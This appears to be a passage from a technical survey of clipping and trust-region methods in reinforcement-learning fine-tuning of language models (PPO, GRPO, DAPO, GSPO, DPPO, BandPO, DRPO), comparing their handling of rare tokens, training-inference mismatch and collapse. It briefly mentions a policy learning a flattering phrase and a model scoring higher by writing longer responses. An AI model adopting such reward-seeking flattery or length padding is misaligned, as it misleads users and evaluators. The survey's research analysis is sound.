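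Suppose a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and all the others shrink in proportion. The total variation distance is 0.0099. If the token sampled from the old policy is the rare one, the one-token estimate of this distance is 49.5, although the distance cannot exceed 1. If it is any other token, the estimate is 0.005.

The ratio exaggerates changes to rare tokens and understates changes to common ones. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with two cases.

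| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Effect of a clip range of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | removes the gradient if the advantage is positive |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | none |

The second change moves 19 times as much probability as the first, but its ratio is still inside the interval.

Rare tokens together make up enough of a response to matter. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8 per cent of the text sampled from a model with 30 billion parameters, or about 78 tokens in a response of 1,000.

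A rare token can still become common over many rounds, like the flattering phrase in the RLHF example. But each of those rounds needs a sampled response that contains the token and scores above its group's average, and there may not be one.

Qi and colleagues tested whether this delay matters by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model without clipping only for tokens with an old probability below 0.1. Rewards rose considerably faster. This is better evidence than the two cases because it shows that clipping held back useful changes. Most of the tokens that ordinary clipping affected had probabilities below 0.15, and many came at points where the model was unsure how to continue.

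### Ratios that differ from 1 before any update

With large language models, ratios often differ from 1 even at the first gradient step. One program, the *inference engine*, generates text quickly, and another computes the gradients. The two do their arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, a discrepancy called the *training-inference mismatch*.

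Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 in the inference engine and 0.0013 in the training program. Its ratio is 1.3 before any update to the policy, so if its advantage is positive, clipping at 1.2 removes its gradient, even though the two probabilities differ by only 0.0003. Qi and colleagues compared the two programs on a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the ratio fluctuated widely for rare tokens, while the difference in probability was much more stable.

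Yao and colleagues note that the mismatch can increase with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and with *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. If a small numerical difference changes which subnetworks a model uses, the probabilities can change a lot.

A common workaround is to recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training program and use them as the denominator of the ratio. The ratios then start at 1, but the recomputed policy differs slightly from the one that generated the text. This is an example of the distinction Hilton and colleagues draw between the policy that collected the data and the policy used as the anchor for clipping.

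Qi and colleagues tested the workaround on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 mathematics problems. The original model could already solve every problem some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100 per cent accuracy. A method that clipped relative to recomputed probabilities collapsed. Their own method stayed stable with the inference engine's probabilities but collapsed with recomputed ones. Using the inference engine's probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which they estimate takes about a quarter of the computation used in training.

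Methods with no limit on the update collapsed on the same problems, and the mismatch grew as they collapsed. To find the cause, Qi and colleagues looked for the weakest limit that would prevent the collapse. They succeeded by blocking the gradient only for tokens that had a negative advantage and whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5, while a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5 per cent of updates crossed the 0.5 threshold, so a few very large reductions in probability seem to have caused the collapse. They suspect that strongly discouraging a high-probability token damages what the model learned earlier.

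A low learning rate could replace a limit in Engstrom and colleagues' robot experiments, but these results suggest that it can't always do so. The evidence is mixed, though. Yao and colleagues trained without a limit in six settings and got strong results in some. In three, performance later fell, most clearly for a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy dropped from 25 to 17 per cent.

### Raising only the upper limit

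The simplest response to the bias against rare tokens is to give the ratio more room to rise. *DAPO* uses separate limits:

$$\mathrm{clip}\left(w,\ 1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\ 1+\epsilon_{\mathrm{high}}\right), \qquad \epsilon_{\mathrm{low}} = 0.2,\quad \epsilon_{\mathrm{high}} = 0.28$$

The team call this *Clip-Higher* and use it to prevent *entropy collapse*, in which the policy becomes nearly certain of each token early in training and its responses to a prompt become almost identical. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. They did not loosen the lower limit because that would let updates push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

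They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. In each round, they sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and took 16 gradient steps. The table shows the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for secondary school students, as they added changes one at a time.

| Change added | Score |
|---|---|
| none (plain GRPO) | 30 |
| leave out responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
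| raise the upper limit to 1.28 | 38 |
| penalise overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| give every token the same weight | 42 |
| use only prompts with both correct and wrong responses | 50 |

The higher limit added 2 of the 20 points. This is less than one problem, since AIME 2024 has only 30. The gain may also depend on the order of the changes, because each builds on the previous ones. The higher limit also raised the policy's entropy, as intended. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adopted the separate limits for prolonged training and reports the same benefit.

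The change in weighting addresses GRPO's division by response length, which gives a token in a 10,000-token response a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. The DAPO paper reports that this division made training less effective at encouraging good long solutions and discouraging long, repetitive ones.

Critics say that Clip-Higher eases the problem without fixing its cause. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that Clip-Higher raises the ceiling for a token with probability 0.01 only from 0.012 to 0.0128, while the ceiling for a token with probability 0.8 rises from 0.96 to 1. The already dominant token therefore gains 50 times as much room. The paper has the same corresponding author as *DAPO*, which introduced Clip-Higher.

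Qi and colleagues also dispute which limit matters. They removed one limit at a time for tokens with an old probability below 0.1:

- Without the upper limit, entropy stayed high but learning was barely faster.
- Without the lower limit, learning was much faster at first, but entropy then collapsed and performance fell.
- Without either limit, learning was both fast and stable.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that helps explain the pattern. Clipping tends to reduce entropy at the upper limit and increase it at the lower limit. Removing both limits keeps the two effects roughly in balance.

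### One ratio for the whole response

In this kind of training, the reward is given for a whole response, so the ratio could also be calculated for the whole response. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives GRPO's objective in this form, with the response's new probability divided by its old probability. This ratio becomes extreme when responses are long. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1 per cent more likely, the ratio is about 21,000.

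GSPO, another variant of GRPO, avoids this by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

In the example, $s_i$ is 1.01. The clip range for $s_i$ has to be much narrower than PPO's, and Jia and colleagues say its width is usually about 0.001. Even a narrow range allows a large change in the probability of the whole response. At $s_i = 1.003$, a 1,000-token response is 20 times as likely as before.

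Averaging makes one rare token much less influential. In a response of 2,000 tokens, a single ratio of 100 raises $s_i$ only to 1.0023. But averaging also hides large changes. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 lowers $s_i$ by just 0.0001, and increases in other tokens' probabilities can cancel even that. When $s_i$ passes its limit, clipping removes the gradient of every token in the response.

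In Jia and colleagues' tests, GSPO was the strongest method with fixed limits. Their objection is that the limit is the same for easy and hard prompts. A correct response to a hard prompt has a large advantage, so its ratio rises quickly and reaches the limit early, although it is the response from which the policy has most to learn. Their method, GAPO, therefore sets the upper limit by the number $c$ of correct responses among $k$:

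$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{high}}(c) = \epsilon_{\mathrm{low}} + \left(\epsilon_{\mathrm{max}} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{low}}\right)\frac{k-c}{k-1}$$

With eight responses, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{low}} = 0.003$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{max}} = 0.005$, the clipping range is 0.005 when only one response is correct, 0.0041 when four are correct, and 0.003 when all eight are correct.

On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 28.5 per cent of problems per attempt before training, 41.3 per cent after GSPO and 44.0 per cent after GAPO. It solved 73.3 per cent of problems at least once in 16 attempts after GSPO and 76.7 per cent after GAPO, a difference of one problem.

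In a more informative test, Jia and colleagues trained another model of the same size with fixed limits for 600 steps, until clipping became frequent. They then switched one copy to GAPO and kept training another with the fixed limits. The GAPO copy solved more problems. Both copies shared the same first 600 steps, so earlier differences in training can't explain the gap.

### Keeping the gradient of clipped tokens

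A method called CISPO, from the 2025 report on the model MiniMax-M1, limits how strongly a token counts but never removes it. In Qi and colleagues' description, it is a policy gradient with truncated ratios:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min(w_t,\, c)\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $c$ is a fixed cap. In PPO, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 100 contributes nothing. With a cap of 5, it would contribute as if its ratio were 5, so its probability could continue to rise.

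Truncating the weight prevents one token from dominating the gradient, but it doesn't stop the policy from moving further. Qi and colleagues object that CISPO has no trust region. In their test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, CISPO collapsed earlier than the same method without truncation. They suggest that truncation systematically weakens rare tokens, since those have large ratios. CISPO also collapsed in one of their runs with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

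These results come from developers of a competing method. They show that CISPO can fail when the mismatch is large, but not how often it fails under the settings its own developers chose.

### A mask based on how much probability moved

Qi and colleagues' alternative, *divergence proximal policy optimization* (DPPO), keeps the idea of switching off gradients but changes the test. Its objective is the sum of $M_t\,w_t\,\hat{A}_t$ over the tokens, with

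$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{A}_t\,(w_t - 1) > 0 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $D_t$ is an estimate of how far the distribution has moved and $\delta$ is the limit. The mask applies only if the token's gradient would move its probability further from the old value, so harmful changes still get corrected, as they do with PPO's minimum.

Computing $D_t$ over a whole vocabulary at every step would take too much memory. The simplest estimate treats all the other tokens as one, which makes the total variation distance

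$$D_t = \left|\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right|$$

With the recommended limit of 0.15, this reverses PPO's result in both earlier cases. The rare token keeps its gradient because it has moved by only 0.0099, while the common token, which has moved by 0.19, loses its gradient.

The estimate still depends only on the sampled token, so $D_t$ is zero if that token's probability stays at 0.5 while two other tokens swap probabilities. A fuller version of DPPO also tracks the 20 most likely tokens, which would catch most such changes. It performed about the same as the simple version, so missing these changes doesn't seem to have mattered much in practice.

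Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with two other methods, CISPO and GRPO with Clip-Higher, in five large settings on about 13,000 mathematics problems. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and finished with higher scores. It never collapsed, whereas each of the other two collapsed in at least one setting. All three methods used the inference engine's probabilities as the anchor, so differences in anchor don't distort the comparison.

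For mixture-of-experts models, a standard remedy for the mismatch between training and inference is *rollout router replay*, which makes the training program use the same subnetworks that the inference engine used. DPPO did better without this remedy than the other methods did with it, and adding the remedy improved DPPO further.

DPPO also raised the reward faster than GRPO in two RLHF experiments. A higher score from a reward model doesn't necessarily mean a better model, but one of the trained models also had a length-corrected win rate of 80.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark.

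### Limits that depend on the token's probability

Yao and colleagues show that one can rewrite DPPO's simple test as an ordinary limit on the ratio:

$$|w_t - 1| \le \frac{\delta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The interval is wide for rare tokens and narrow for common ones. Li and colleagues' method, BandPO, finds the highest and lowest ratios a token can have while the whole distribution stays within a given divergence of the old one. They prove that at these extremes the probabilities of all the other tokens scale by the same factor, so the problem has only one unknown. When the divergence is total variation distance, the result is the same as DPPO's limit.

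For their experiments, they use the KL divergence. A token with old probability $p$ can then move to any $q$ for which

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le \delta$$

There is no explicit solution for $q$, so BandPO finds the two limits numerically for each token. This adds computation, which Li and colleagues suggest reducing by computing a table of limits in advance.

Cai and colleagues propose a third formula in their method, RIPO. They approximate the KL divergence and require each token to use at most the same share of it, which gives

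$$|w_t - 1| \le \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}}$$

The table compares where each rule stops rewarding a change, using the papers' limits of 0.15 for DPPO, 0.05 for BandPO and 0.02 for RIPO.

| Rule | 0.0001 can rise to | 0.01 can rise to | 0.8 can rise to | 0.99 can fall to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, range 0.2 | 0.00012 | 0.012 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| DAPO | 0.00013 | 0.013 | 1 | 0.79 |
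| RIPO | 0.0015 | 0.024 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| BandPO | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| DPPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

DPPO allows the largest probability increases for rare tokens, and BandPO has the tightest limits for common ones. RIPO would still clip a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01.

RIPO's limit for high-probability tokens is looser than intended because its formula includes only the sampled token's share of the divergence. When a token's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.93, the other tokens lose almost two thirds of theirs, and this loss accounts for most of the total divergence. If the other tokens shrink in proportion, the exact divergence at RIPO's limit is about 0.083 for a token at 0.8 and 0.005 for one at 0.01, although the formula gives the same value for both. Cai and colleagues nevertheless report that RIPO improves on GRPO by up to 60 per cent on AIME 2024.

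Li and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, Clip-Higher and BandPO, and repeated every experiment three times. The table shows the average score per attempt on three mathematics competitions.

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

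Clip-Higher improved on plain GRPO by 2 to 3 points for three of the four models. BandPO added another 0.8 to 3.1 points. However, its advantage depends on the choice of $\delta$. When $\delta$ was changed from 0.05, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 20.4 at 0.03 and 20.3 at 0.10, both slightly below Clip-Higher. The 7-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of Clip-Higher at all three values.

In the runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO and BandPO clipped a similar share of tokens overall. With GRPO, about 20 per cent of all clipping limited increases in the probability of tokens that started below 0.2. This share reached up to 60 per cent in the first 50 steps, when entropy fell rapidly. With BandPO, it was almost zero. BandPO's entropy settled at about 0.2, ten times as high as GRPO's.

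Tighter limits for common tokens also helped. When Li and colleagues kept the looser limits for rare tokens but gave common tokens the same room as Clip-Higher does, the average score fell for all four models, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. This supports Qi and colleagues' claim that the ratio is too permissive for common tokens as well as too strict for rare ones.

### Penalties in place of clipping

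All the masks and clipped limits switch off the gradient at a boundary. CFPO, from Çağatan and colleagues, instead applies the quadratic penalty from *Simple Policy Optimization* (SPO) to language models. They trained 80 models for reasoning, varying how often they reused each batch. CFPO learned more slowly than GRPO at first but reached similar accuracy. Its main benefit was that it tolerated heavier reuse. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes over each batch and usually collapsed at 16, while CFPO remained stable for longer.

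In RLHF, the penalty reduced side effects. The table compares it with RLOO on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both with the reference penalty.

| Measure | Before RL | RLOO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| IFEval | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |

RLOO slightly leads CFPO in the raw comparisons but falls behind once AlpacaEval corrects for length, so RLOO had gained more from writing longer responses. CFPO also lost less of the original model's ability to follow precise instructions.

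Yao and colleagues object that this penalty still depends on the ratio. Each token's gradient has a weight of $1 - |w_t-1|/\epsilon$ when the token is moving away from its old probability, where $\epsilon$ plays the role of the clip range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a ratio of 100, the weight is −494, so one rare token could dominate a whole batch. Their method, DRPO, multiplies the penalty by the token's old probability:

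$$w_t\hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\left(w_t-1\right)^2$$

The weight is then $1 - |\pi_\theta - \pi_{\mathrm{old}}|/\delta$ when a token's probability is moving away from its old value, and $1 + |\pi_\theta - \pi_{\mathrm{old}}|/\delta$ when it is moving back. The first weight reaches zero at DPPO's boundary and is negative beyond it, which pulls the probability back. Both weights are bounded because no probability can change by more than 1.

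In six settings, including two with 8-bit numbers, DRPO matched or exceeded the best final accuracy of GRPO, SPO, DPPO and training without a limit. GRPO and SPO were generally unstable, and with 8-bit numbers they often collapsed early. A variant that behaved like DPPO inside the boundary and like DRPO outside it did as well as full DRPO, so most of the gain seems to come from pulling back tokens that have crossed the boundary.

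Yao and colleagues give a threshold of 12.5 for DRPO, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If that is $\delta$ in the formula, the weight always lies between 0.92 and 1.08 and no gradient ever reverses. The number may instead refer to a coefficient with a different scale.

CFPO and SPO have the same loss, but Çağatan and colleagues report stable training with it, while Yao and colleagues report frequent instability. The choice of models may explain the difference. Çağatan and colleagues used ordinary models with up to 8 billion parameters, while many of Yao and colleagues' runs used mixture-of-experts models or 8-bit numbers, which increase the mismatch and therefore the ratios of rare tokens. Their frameworks and settings also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

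### How far the methods can be compared

Most of these comparisons come from the developers of one of the competing methods, and some of the papers that agree aren't independent of each other. Yao and colleagues support Qi and colleagues' case against the ratio, but the two papers have four authors in common. Li and colleagues' results on common and rare tokens are stronger support because Li and colleagues are a different group and derive similar limits.

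Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models with each algorithm on the Countdown Game, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and tested them on general reasoning. All three algorithms improved on the original models, and larger groups made GRPO and DAPO more stable and accurate. DAPO did best overall, but only without the rule that keeps just the prompts with mixed results. In the DAPO team's own experiments, that rule brought the largest gain, 8 points. A simple number game and competition mathematics may differ in how many prompts have responses that are all right or all wrong, which would change how useful the rule is.

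DAPO reports a score of 50 points, against 47 for an earlier DeepSeek result on the same base model, with half as many training steps. But its recipe generates extra responses and discards those from prompts where every response got the same result, so half the steps doesn't mean half the computation. DAPO argues that the extra generation adds little time when a few very long responses determine how long each round takes.

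*Scaling Up RL* uses DAPO's separate clipping limits and prompt-selection rule. Yao and colleagues report that Kimi K1.5 and the 2026 model Kimi K2.5 use a form of mirror descent, which limits each update through regularisation and doesn't rely on clipping.
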